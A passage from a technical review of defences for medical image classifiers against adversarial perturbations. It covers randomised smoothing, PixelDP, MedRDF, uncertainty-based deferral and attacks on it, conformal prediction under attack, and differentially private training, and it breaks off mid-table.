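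Any accuracy lost on unaltered images matters because nearly all the images a hospital handles are unaltered. In the ImageNet tests by *NAPPure*, DiffPure lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 75.8% to 69.9% and raised it on photographs with small added perturbations from 0% to 46.9%. At these rates, if every error counts equally, cleaning all images is worthwhile only when attackers have altered more than about 11% of them. The true share is probably far lower, since no attack on a diagnostic model in clinical use has been publicly confirmed. The case for cleaning would be stronger if a successful attack did much more harm than an ordinary error, or if cleaning barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images, as with the adversarially trained network of Stalder and colleagues. A hospital could also clean only the images that look suspicious, but its protection would then depend on how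 reliably it could detect altered images.

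## Can random noise at prediction time guarantee a diagnosis?

Cleaning an image comes with no guarantee, because a filter that stops one attack may fail against the next. Randomised smoothing mathematically guarantees that no attack below a stated size will change the diagnosis, though the diagnosis may still be wrong. The guaranteed sizes are also small. In the fullest medical study, none covers a change of one brightness level to every pixel.

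### How randomised smoothing works

The system makes many copies of the incoming image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise comes from a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, the developer chooses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same if an attacker changes the image by less than

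R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 1.28). R is the certified radius, measured in L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The proof considers the worst model that could have produced the vote, meaning the one whose majority shrinks fastest when an attacker shifts the image and all its noisy copies with it. That model has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift, at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. A shift of exactly that length ties the vote, so any shorter shift leaves the majority in place. The proof holds for any network, whatever its size or design.

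The system estimates the probability because it can't compute it exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top answer and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with 99.9% confidence. If the model classifies 90,300 of the 100,000 copies as malignant, the bound is about 0.90. The system abstains if the bound is one half or less.

The guarantee doesn't cover the attack on the two-pixel model from the first section. With σ = 0.25, the model labels about 56% of noisy copies of the patient's image "disease", which gives a certified radius of 0.04, smaller than the attack's L2 size of 0.07. The model also labels about 55% of noisy copies of the attacked image "healthy", so the wrong diagnosis gets a valid certificate too, with a radius of 0.03. Smoothing never changes the answers of a linear model like this one and only measures how far the image lies from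 the decision boundary.

For a hospital, a certificate on a received image means that if someone altered the image by less than R, the original would have received the same diagnosis.

### What the radius covers

With σ = 0.25 and a bound of 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. Changing every pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, makes a change with an L2 size of √50,176 × 1/255 = 0.88, which is already too large for the certificate to cover. Many attacks use a budget of 8/255 per pixel, which allows an L2 size of 7.0, about 22 times R.

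More votes and more noise both enlarge the radius. If all 100,000 copies agreed, σ = 0.25 would give a radius of 0.95, just enough to cover a change of one brightness level in every pixel. With 100 copies, a unanimous vote would give 0.38. But more noise also hides more of the image, as Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet photographs show. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a radius of at least the stated size.

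| Noise (σ) | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

In medicine, a large radius can be a fault, because the guarantee covers changes caused by disease as well as changes made by an attacker. A speck that covers four pixels and is 0.05 brighter than its surroundings has an L2 size of 0.10. If the system certifies a healthy image with a radius of 0.32, adding that speck cannot change the answer, so the model will miss it. Larger and brighter findings avoid this problem because they fall outside the radius. For example, a nodule of 20 by 20 pixels that is 0.3 brighter than its surroundings has an L2 size of 6. For the same reason, the certificate does not protect against an attacker who paints in a nodule.

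Cohen and colleagues argue that averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the noise, so larger images tolerate more of it and allow larger radii. This helps only with findings that remain visible after averaging.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. At that rate, a CT scan of 300 slices would take about nine hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster on everyday photographs, by replacing much of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network. Voting with 100 copies, without computing a radius, took 0.15 seconds per photograph, but the system abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker could also force abstentions by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied, which would delay a diagnosis without falsifying it.

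### PixelDP and the mathematics of privacy

A year earlier, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) had introduced smoothing under the name PixelDP. PixelDP treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records, then applies differential privacy so that small changes to the pixels can change each class's average score only slightly.

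The developer chooses an attack size the system should withstand and adds noise in proportion to it, either to the image or after an early layer of the network. Lecuyer and colleagues set the privacy budget to 1 and a small extra allowance to 0.05. With these settings, an attack of the chosen size cannot lower the top class's average score from s to below (s − 0.05)/2.72, or raise another class's average score from t to above 2.72t + 0.05.

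Suppose "malignant" averages 0.93 over the noisy runs and the next class averages 0.05. The attack can lower the first score to 0.32 at worst and raise the second to 0.19 at most, so "malignant" still wins and PixelDP certifies the answer. If the averages were 0.80 and 0.15, the limits would be 0.28 and 0.46. Because the first limit is below the second, PixelDP could not certify the answer, even if no attack could actually change it.

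PixelDP's guarantee is looser than the later one from Cohen and colleagues. If 93% of noisy copies vote for the top class and 5% for the next, noise of σ = 0.25 in the image gives a radius of at most about 0.12 by PixelDP's method and 0.37 by Cohen and colleagues' simplified formula, ignoring sampling error. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, also rates Cohen and colleagues' approach as the best-performing.

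On ImageNet, PixelDP designed for attacks of size 0.1 lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 77.5% to 68.3%. It certified correct answers on 59% of photographs for attacks of up to 0.09. A certified prediction typically required about 300 runs of the network and took 42 times as long as an ordinary one.

PixelDP shares its mathematics with private training but protects something else:

| | PixelDP | Differentially private training |
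|---|---|---|
| The "database" | The image awaiting diagnosis | The training set |
| A "record" | A pixel | A patient's data |
| What the noise limits | The effect of altered pixels on the model's scores | The effect of one patient's data on the trained model |

PixelDP also adds noise during training so that the network learns to predict accurately despite it, but this noise does not limit what the network can learn from any one patient. Lecuyer and colleagues state that their training does not make the training data private, and *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) makes the same point. A PixelDP model could certify its prediction for a new patient's X-ray and still reveal that an earlier patient's record was in its training set.

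### MedRDF: voting with a pretrained medical model

Networks trained only on clean images often fail on noisy ones, so developers usually retrain them with noise before smoothing. *MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) avoids retraining. It makes 10,000 noisy copies of an image, denoises each with a simple filter before the model classifies it, and takes a majority vote.

They tested it on 3,886 chest X-rays, labelled as COVID-19, viral pneumonia or normal, and on 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, which they shrank to 28 by 28 pixels. Without the filter, Gaussian noise cut one network's accuracy on unaltered X-rays from 94.4% to 28.8%. The best combination under attack was usually salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, followed by a median filter. The table shows the same network's accuracy on X-rays, with and without a 100-step PGD attack at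 a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Unaltered X-rays | Attacked X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Median filter alone | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 66.2% | 54.8% |
| ComDefend | 88.3% | 63.2% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 65.0% |
| MedRDF | 91.2% | 89.6% |

Xu and colleagues' comparison lists 95.6% for MedRDF on unaltered X-rays, but that figure comes from a version that used a Gaussian blur instead of a median filter and scored only 54.0% under the same attack. On skin lesions, MedRDF lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images from 74.1% to 69.0% and raised it under attack from zero to 64.1%. Each X-ray took 3.8 seconds with 10,000 copies and 0.1 seconds with 100. Using 100 copies lowered accuracy under the attacks they tried by only about a point.

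The attacks appear to have targeted the original network rather than the voting system. With a larger network, MedRDF correctly classified 68.7% of unaltered skin images but 78.5% of those altered by a seven-step PGD attack. An attack designed to defeat the vote should not raise its accuracy. The adversarially trained model probably faced attacks computed against it directly, which would make the comparison in the table unfair to it.

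MedRDF also reports a confidence measure, the Robust Metric:

RM = K × (votes for the top class − votes for the next class) / number of copies,

where K is the number of possible diagnoses. If the three X-ray diagnoses receive 7,000, 2,000 and 1,000 votes, RM is 3 × 5,000/10,000 = 1.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that a doctor should re-examine X-rays that score below 1. With the larger network, 7.8% of unaltered X-rays did so, and they included about five in six of the system's errors. The results under attack were similar.

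The Robust Metric is useful for choosing cases to review, but it is not a certificate. The paper's one formal guarantee limits the chance that 10,000 noisy copies of an image give a different answer from unlimited copies, and it does not cover altered images. Cohen and colleagues' formula does not apply to salt-and-pepper noise. It would apply to the version with Gaussian noise, because the filter and network together count as one model, but the certified radius could be tiny. An X-ray can score 1 when the top class gets only five-ninths of the votes, which would certify a radius of 0.014 at σ = 0.1. The attacks in the test could change a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels by about 500 times that distance.

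### Certified results on medical images

Certified results in medicine are still scarce. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) report the most detailed ones in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*. They certified outlines of organs on chest X-rays, skin lesions and structures in colonoscopy images. They added Gaussian noise to each image, removed it with a diffusion model trained on everyday photographs, and ran an ordinary segmentation model. They repeated this 110 times per image, 10 times to guess each pixel's label and 100 times to certify it. The system abstained on any pixel for which it could not establish a vote share above 75%, so the certified radius was always σ × 0.67.

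The table gives Dice scores for their best-performing model on a set of 247 chest X-rays. The first row gives the score without smoothing, and the others give the score certified at each radius.

| Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The noise barely affected the outlines of the lungs but ruined those of the clavicles, the smallest structures in the test. The system would probably outline a small tumour no better. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Laousy and colleagues left out the pixels on which the system abstained, up to 12% of the total for this model. The X-rays measured 512 by 512 pixels, so the largest radius covers a change of only about a third of a brightness level to every pixel.

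An alternative using a segmentation model trained on noisy images did slightly better at the smallest radius, scoring 0.83 for the clavicles, but fell to between 0 and 0.07 for all three structures at the largest radius. It also lowered the Dice score for lungs on unaltered X-rays from 0.97 to 0.91.

Newer medical work has not filled the gap. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) combined smoothing with adversarial training in a model that answers questions about medical images. The version that performed best under attack scored 91.5% on unaltered images and 84.5% under PGD. The same kind of model without adversarial training scored 94.3% and 25.1%. These figures measure resistance to one attack. The paper promises certified guarantees in its abstract but reports no certified accuracy, and it lists the heavy computation needed to certify models of this size as a limitation. Certifying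 all 17,662 test questions with 100,000 noisy copies each would take almost 1.8 billion runs of a model with four billion parameters. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes PromptSmooth, which reduces the computation by adapting a medical model's text prompts, instead of the whole model, to cope with Gaussian noise.

In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) set out to certify a model's confidence instead of its diagnosis. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in 90% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.9. Their method groups cases by confidence and calculates how far confidence and accuracy could differ in each group under a perturbation of L2 size 0.1. To do this, it adds together the gap measured on unaltered images, an allowance for sampling error, and the largest change in confidence that the model's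 gradients predict. The method needs no noisy copies or retraining.

Across eight medical image datasets, the calculated limit held for 90% to 99% of groups with vision transformers, a common type of network. On three other datasets, whose test images differ from the training images, it held much less often, and with a different network under the PGD attack it held for only 23% of groups. A strict certificate would not depend on the attack in this way. The method uses the gradient at the original image to estimate how steeply confidence changes nearby, but a neural network's confidence can change much faster a short distance away.

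## Does a model's uncertainty reveal that an input was altered?

Uncertainty estimation flags doubtful cases for a clinician, whereas cleaning and smoothing try to keep the diagnosis correct. In tests, it has detected many altered inputs. But an attack can make a model give a wrong answer with lower estimated uncertainty than it had for the original image, and some attacks target the uncertainty measure itself.

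### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model can be unsure because the image is ambiguous. Bacterial and viral pneumonia, for example, can look alike on an X-ray, and more training data would not help the model tell them apart. Researchers call this aleatoric, or data, uncertainty. A model can also be unsure because it has not learned enough, as when a model trained on adults receives a child's scan. More examples would reduce this epistemic, or model, uncertainty. In theory, an adversarial example should raise epistemic uncertainty, because the attack moves the image away from the training data.

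To separate the two, a developer needs several predictions for the same image. Monte Carlo dropout gets them from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off for predictions, but here they leave it on:

1. Run the image through the network with a random set of units switched off, and record the probabilities.
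2. Repeat this many times, with a new random set each time.
3. Average the probabilities to get the prediction, and measure how much the runs differ.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found little benefit beyond 20 to 30 runs.

A deep ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, often five, each trained separately from different random starting parameters. This multiplies the computation needed for training. The networks tend to agree on images like those in the training data and may disagree on other images.

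Two formulas summarise the predictions. Write p̄ for the average probabilities and pₘ for those of member m. The predictive entropy measures total uncertainty:

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(c) ln p̄(c), summed over the possible diagnoses c.

With two diagnoses, it runs from 0, when one has all the probability, to 0.69, when they are equally likely. Mutual information measures the part that comes from disagreement:

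I = H(p̄) − average of H(pₘ) over the members.

The table applies both to five members that estimate the probability of disease.

| Members' probabilities | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.61 |

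In the second row, the entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673. Every member gives the same probabilities, so the mutual information is zero and the entropy is attributed to ambiguity in the image. In the third row, the average is the same, but the members make conflicting predictions, each with near certainty, so almost all the entropy is model uncertainty.

The share of uncertainty attributed to the model depends on the estimation method. In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025), dropout gave an average entropy of 0.009 and mutual information of 0.002, while an ensemble gave 0.021 and 0.013. Model uncertainty was therefore about a fifth of the total with dropout and about three-fifths with the ensemble. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* describes the methods in common medical use as often unreliable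 and tending to underestimate model uncertainty.

### How deferral works, and how an attack gets past it

A developer can use a model's uncertainty to decide which cases to pass to a clinician. The developer calculates the uncertainty for images with known diagnoses, ranks the images by it, and chooses a threshold. The system then passes any new image above the threshold to a clinician. Coverage is the share of cases the model keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a photograph classifier that was wrong about 5% of the time overall, but only about 0.5% on the 80% of images it was most confident about.

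The linear X-ray model from the first section, with its 65,536 weights of magnitude 0.01, shows how an attack can defeat this. Suppose a diseased patient's image scores 0.20, which gives a probability of disease of 0.55 and an entropy of 0.69. If the system defers cases with entropy above 0.5, it sends this one to a clinician. An attack that changes each pixel by 0.0005 lowers the score to −0.13 and flips the diagnosis, but the entropy is still 0.69, so the system still defers the case. If the attack changes each pixel by 0.005, the score falls to −3.08. The model then assigns "healthy" a probability of 0.96 and the entropy drops to 0.18, so the system accepts the wrong diagnosis instead of deferring the case.

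Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that standard attacks lower predictive entropy as a by-product of raising the probability of one wrong class. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between the model's sampled predictions, cannot exceed predictive entropy, so an attack that drives the entropy close to zero does the same to mutual information.

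### Which measures detect ordinary attacks?

Smith and Gal tested mutual information and entropy on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network pre-trained on ImageNet, added dropout near its output and ran each image 20 times. They then measured how well each quantity separated attacked photographs from a mixture of ordinary and randomly noisy ones. Against a repeated version of FGSM at the smaller of two budgets, mutual information had an AUC of 0.73. Entropy had an AUC of 0.07, meaning that when an attacked image was paired with an unattacked one, the attacked image had the higher entropy only 7% of the time. The researchers suggest that many of the natural photographs were ambiguous to the network. Flagging low entropy instead would have given an AUC of 0.93, but a hospital that did this would send its clearest cases to clinicians, and an attacker could avoid the flag by stopping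 the attack sooner.

Against a single-step attack, neither measure did much better than chance (0.56 for mutual information and 0.43 for entropy). *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) also found that the best measure depends on the attack. Measures of model uncertainty worked best against PGD, but measures of total and data uncertainty worked better against FGSM, and a hospital cannot know in advance which attack it will face.

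Smith and Gal also found a weakness in dropout. They built a two-dimensional map of handwritten digits and generated an image from each point. In some regions, the images were meaningless but the network was confident. An attack can exploit these regions, though combining several dropout networks removed some of them.

Other experiments have found large rises in uncertainty under attack. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), PGD raised the uncertainty of one image from 0.222 to 2.454 at a budget of 0.02 and to 5.614 at 0.03. *AEGIS*, a 2026 detector for camera images that uses a related measure, had an AUC of 0.96 against FGSM but 0.88 against geometric changes. These results show that ordinary attacks often cause detectable changes in uncertainty or related measures, though neither study used medical images.

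### An ensemble for heart traces

An ensemble detects an attack only if its members respond differently to it. But attacks often transfer between networks trained on the same task, because the networks tend to learn the same features. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tried to prevent this transfer in ensembles of three networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity).

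They combined decorrelation with Fourier partitioning. Decorrelation trains the networks one after another and adds a penalty to the loss when a linear formula can predict a new network's features from an earlier one's. Fourier partitioning gives one network the full signal and each of the other two a different frequency band. Decorrelation added about 10 minutes to the nearly six hours each network took to train, and partitioning added no noticeable time.

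The researchers used two datasets, one of single-channel recordings in four classes and one of 12-channel recordings in nine. They ran white-box attacks on all three networks, switching from one to the next at each step. They used PGD and added a smoothed version because PGD leaves square-edged marks that a real heart would not produce. They measured uncertainty by mutual information, rescaled using the range found in training.

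The table gives results for the single-channel recordings under PGD with a budget of 50 in the signal's own units. "Errors flagged" is the share of wrong answers that the system marked as uncertain, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

| Ensemble | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Errors flagged, unaltered | Errors flagged, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 2.8% | 13.8% | 15.9% |
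| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6% | 5.6% | 19.6% | 68.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 53.3% | 17.0% | 22.8% |

The decorrelated and partitioned ensemble still got almost every attacked recording wrong, but it flagged over four times as many of its errors as the ordinary ensemble. It was not simply flagging everything, since 81.1% of its answers on unaltered recordings were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, against 81.7% for the ordinary ensemble. Adversarial training gave many more correct answers under attack but flagged few of its errors. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered 12-channel recordings from 80.3% to 58.4%, while the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble lost no accuracy.

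Wiedeman and Wang also simulated deferral on a dataset in which half the recordings were attacked. They let the ensemble decide the cases it was most certain about and assumed that clinicians got the rest right. Decorrelation with partitioning left fewer errors than the ordinary ensemble on both datasets. However, real clinicians make mistakes, and no hospital would expect half its recordings to be attacked.

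A more important limit is that the attacks were designed only to make the answers wrong. Each network could therefore give a different wrong answer, and the system measures that disagreement. An attacker who knew about the deferral rule could choose one wrong diagnosis and push all three networks towards it.

### Detecting attacks on medical images

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, measure instability instead of disagreement. Their detector adds faint random noise to an image and checks how far the model's output moves. The noise should barely change the output for a clean image, but it should disrupt a tuned perturbation and move the output back towards the correct diagnosis. The detector flags the image if the change exceeds twice the standard deviation of the changes for clean images. It repeats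 the test eight times and uses the median.

The researchers tested three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with four kinds of attack. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. It also outperformed an established detector that models the network's hidden-layer outputs.

These averages leave out failed attacks and images that the model misclassified before any attack. When the researchers included all 624 chest X-rays for one network, detection fell to 86.1%. Missing a failed attack does little harm, so this lower figure may understate the detector's usefulness.

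The design of the attacks raises a more serious doubt, because each repeated attack stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped. This leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can flip the diagnosis back. In the linear X-ray example, this corresponds to the change of 0.0005 per pixel, which the entropy threshold also caught. An attacker could continue until the wrong diagnosis survived the noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that such an attack would be hard to construct, but did not try to build one.

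Other recent medical work uses attack methods to improve uncertainty estimates rather than to detect altered inputs. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses an adversarial search to find fragile pixels, and reports better reliability than earlier methods on two datasets that several experts had annotated. This helps clinicians see which parts of an outline to distrust, whether or not anyone has altered the scan.

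### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

An early dropout detector caught 96% of adversarial photographs with a false alarm rate of 1%. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) recount in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* that Carlini and Wagner then evaded it 98% of the time, although they needed a much larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's attack raised the average probability of one wrong class across many dropout runs. The uncertainty rose as the image crossed the decision boundary, then fell as all the runs predicted the same wrong class.

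An attacker who leaves the diagnosis alone does not have to cross that boundary. Galil and El-Yaniv designed an attack that changes only the confidence:

1. Find the direction in which small pixel changes raise the model's confidence in its current answer.
2. If the answer is correct, move the image the opposite way to lower the confidence. If it is wrong, move the image in that direction to raise the confidence.
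3. If the answer changes, halve the step and try again.

They tested a black-box version on ImageNet photographs with an ensemble of five networks, and calculated the directions using surrogates of the same design. The last column of the table averages the error rate among accepted images across all possible coverage levels.

| Largest change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Accuracy | Average error among accepted images |
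|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.0005 | 77.6% | 8.3% |
| 0.005 | 77.6% | 27.9% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 38.1% |

Deferring images at random would have given an average error of 22.4%, the ensemble's overall error rate. Deferring them by uncertainty was therefore worse than deferring at random with a change of 0.005, little more than one brightness level in 255. Monte Carlo dropout also failed, and adversarial training gave no significant protection. Monitoring the system's accuracy before deferral would not have revealed the problem.

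This attack requires knowing which of the model's answers are correct. That is hard on a large scale, but a fraudster with a few scans and the radiologist's reports would know. They could then choose scans in which the model had already missed a tumour and prevent the model from deferring them.

Ledda and colleagues call an attack that lowers uncertainty an overconfidence attack, and one that raises it an underconfidence attack. The most effective of their several overconfidence attacks pushes every dropout run or ensemble member towards the answer that is already most likely. At a budget of 8/255 on small photographs, it reduced the variance between predictions to about 0.000001 for a five-member ensemble and 0.0001 for networks trained with dropout. They concluded that ensembles were the least robust method and dropout the most robust. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than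 a single network, which is a different comparison and so compatible with this result.

The attack also disrupted the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 photographs of familiar kinds with 900 of unfamiliar kinds and altered the unfamiliar ones. As the permitted alteration grew, the systems began to reject familiar photographs before unfamiliar ones.

An underconfidence attack would overload clinicians with deferred cases. In one example, an attacker raises the uncertainty of tumour outlines to create unnecessary work. Raising uncertainty may be easier than lowering it. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found it easier to raise a model's entropy on familiar handwritten digits than to lower it on unfamiliar characters. Adversarial training may even make a model more vulnerable. When *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*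 (2025) tested an attack on entropy, an adversarially trained model was less accurate than an undefended one at every attack strength.

### Conformal prediction under attack

Conformal prediction returns a list of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee on how often the list includes the correct one. It works with any classifier:

1. Set aside n images with known diagnoses that the model did not train on.
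2. Give each image a score, such as one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct diagnosis.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and sort the scores. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than q.

With 499 images and a miss rate of 10%, q is the 450th smallest score. If q is 0.70, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30. A system can then defer any case whose list is empty or has more than one diagnosis.

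The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new patient could equally well have been any of the patients in the calibration set. The score of the new patient's correct diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of 500 positions in the ranking, so it has at least a 450 in 500 chance of falling within the threshold. This probability is an average over patients. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* notes that the guarantee does not hold for each grade of disease separately, or for images from another source.

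An attack breaks the assumption because the calibration images are clean and the new one is not. Suppose a model gives an X-ray of bacterial pneumonia probabilities of 0.45 for bacterial pneumonia, 0.40 for viral and 0.15 for normal. With q at 0.70, the list contains both kinds of pneumonia and the system defers. An attacker who moves 0.20 from bacterial to viral changes the probabilities to 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. The list now contains only viral pneumonia, so it omits the correct diagnosis and the system no longer defers. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites experiments in which standard attacks, including PGD, undermined conformal prediction in this way.

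Robust variants lengthen the list to allow for the attack. They calculate how far any perturbation within a budget could have moved each score, and include every diagnosis that might have passed the threshold on the clean image. If an attack can move a probability by at most 0.20, the cut-off falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The attacked X-ray then gets all three diagnoses and goes to a clinician. The drawback is that clinicians must also review more ordinary cases. An unaltered image with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 now gets two diagnoses instead of one.

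The variants differ mainly in how they bound the scores. Early ones used randomised smoothing. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) proves a similar guarantee with one noisy copy of the input instead of many, provided the attacker cannot predict the noise. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a known rate, and also estimates how far ordinary conformal coverage can fall under attack. All these guarantees hold only for attacks within the chosen budget.

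In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) calibrate on attacked images. Stronger attacks during calibration gave higher coverage, and one setting kept coverage near the target over a range of attack strengths. Adversarial training shortened the lists of candidate labels. This approach avoids a worst-case calculation, but the hospital has to guess roughly how strong the attack will be.

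### False alarms and ordinary mistakes

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 scan in 10,000 is attacked, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 5% of clean scans. Out of a million scans, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacked scans and flag 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2%, would be correct.

The average rates that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report raise the figure only to 0.3%. For half its alarms to be right, a detector that caught 95% of attacks would have to limit false alarms to about 1 in 10,500 clean scans. Even the assumed attack rate of 1 in 10,000 is probably too high, given the lack of confirmed attacks.

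How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. A security investigation of 50,000 scans to find 95 attacks would be impractical. Deferral takes less work, because a clinician only has to read the scan. The clinician is also unlikely to be fooled by a faint perturbation that fools the model. The extra readings may also catch the model's ordinary mistakes. If the model is wrong on 5% of ordinary scans, it makes about 50,000 mistakes per million, compared with at most 100 caused by attacks. A threshold that deferred 50,000 scans and caught a fifth of those mistakes would let clinicians review 10,000 errors, or one in every five deferred scans.

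How well real systems do this varies by disease. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty methods on more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets, without any attacks. It measured the share of images a model could keep while holding its error rate to 5%. One method, test-time augmentation, runs the model on slightly altered copies of an image, such as flipped or cropped ones, and measures how much the predictions vary. The table gives results for a general-purpose network.

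| Disease | Images kept, using the model's ordinary confidence | Images kept, using test-time augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 43.7% | 60.8% |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 4.7% | 57.3% |

For diabetic retinopathy, no combination of model and method kept more than 6.0% of the photographs at a 5% error rate. A hospital that required that rate would have to send at least 94% of them to clinicians, which would leave little reason to use the model.

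Ensembles were not worth the extra computation in these tests. The spread of their predictions was a worse guide to errors than ordinary confidence in all nine combinations of disease and model. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) favours ensembles for chest X-rays. The results probably differ partly because the ensemble members in the retinal study shared a frozen network and differed only in a small final layer, which limited how much their predictions could vary. Conformal prediction, which produces a list of possible answers, was more consistent. Its lists contained the correct answer for 86% to 95% of images, against a target of 90%. But Jebeli and colleagues did not systematically measure how long the lists were, and when there are only two possible answers, a list containing both gives a clinician no information.

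Some evidence also suggests that uncertainty estimates help with poor scans and unfamiliar patients. Jebeli and colleagues show a photograph in which the centre of the retina is partly hidden. The model predicted macular degeneration with high confidence, but disagreement between models indicated that someone should check. In the breast ultrasound study, entropy and mutual information both rose when the model received unfamiliar images and its outlines became less accurate. A hospital can test this on its own past scans by checking whether the system would have deferred most of the cases it got wrong.

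## How does private training protect patients, and what does it cost?

Differentially private training protects the patients whose records a model learned from, whereas cleaning, smoothing and deferral protect the patient whose image it is reading. The loss in performance has ranged from about 0.02 of AUC on a large set of chest X-rays to near-total failure at outlining liver tumours in a set of 131 scans. The privacy guarantee usually covers a single image rather than all of a patient's images. At the privacy budgets common in medical research, it does little to limit how accurately the best possible attack could infer whether an image was in the training data.

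### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same training procedure, M. Let D and D′ be training sets that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. Training is random, so each set could produce many different models. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible models O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

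The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The privacy budget ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities to 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 2,981 when ε is 8. The second number, δ, allows a small extra probability. Developers usually set it to about one divided by the number of training records.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let O contain every model that would lead an attacker to conclude that a certain record was in the training data. If the record was there, the probability of landing in O is the attacker's true positive rate. If it was not, the same probability is the false positive rate. The definition then reads

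true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

The table gives the highest true positive rate that this allows, leaving out δ.

| ε | At a 1% false positive rate | At a 0.01% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
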